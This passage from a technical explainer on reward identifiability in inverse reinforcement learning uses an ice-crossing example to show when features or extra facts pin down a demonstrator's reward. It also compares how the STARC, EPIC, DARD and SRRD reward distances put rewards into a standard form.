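A demonstrator with reward A would produce the numbers on the right. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x − y = 40. The two speeds provide two equations, as two environments would. Without the assumption, each speed would have its own pair of rewards, and one equation would not be enough to separate the two rewards in a pair.

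Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general condition for recovering rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. The observer recovers the demonstrator's reward exactly if no nonzero reward in the chosen class is a combination of averaged shaping terms and the costs in the safety limits. Their condition is for R(s,a), but with features of whole transitions one can average each feature over successor states and then apply the same test. If a combination of features averages to zero everywhere, the observer cannot determine its weight from behaviour.

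Features also show which extra fact would be enough to identify the successor-dependent part of the reward. Suppose the reward gives a for reaching the far side, b for a fall, and a further c for walking the long way around. The original behaviour then implies 0.2(b − a) − c = 1. Reward A corresponds to a = 10, b = −30 and c = −9, and reward B to a = 0, b = 10 and c = 1. An observer who learns c, perhaps from the demonstrator's choice between two paths on solid ground, can work out b − a, which is how much the demonstrator values falling relative to reaching the far side. This inference depends on the assumption that the walk has the same reward in both places.

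### Choosing a standard representative

Someone who needs a single reward function but has no evidence about the outcomes can choose a standard representative without assuming which reward function is true. The natural choice is again the average r(s,a), which is 2 for crossing and 1 for going around under both A and B. STARC metrics average rewards in this way and correct for shaping before measuring the distance between them, so the distance between A and B is zero.

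Anyone who publishes a reward in this form should also publish the transition probabilities. Otherwise a reader may see a reward of 2 for both outcomes of crossing and conclude that the demonstrator doesn't care about falling, or may reuse the number on ice, where it no longer holds.

Three other reward distances, EPIC, DARD and SRRD (2025), also put rewards into a standard form before comparing them. But they keep R(s,a,s') as it is and add corrections that depend only on s and s', which removes potential shaping but not redistribution. EPIC's corrections don't use the transition probabilities, and DARD's use them only to choose which transitions to average over. SRRD adapts the corrections to data that cover few of the possible transitions.

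In the ice crossing example, a safe crossing and a trip around the ice both start at the edge and end on the far side, so they receive the same correction. The difference between their rewards remains +9 under A and −1 under B, and no positive rescaling can make those equal. A distance of this kind that covers both transitions therefore distinguishes A from B, even though the two rewards produce the same policy ranking on the original ice. On thinner ice, the difference between A and B can determine which route is better.
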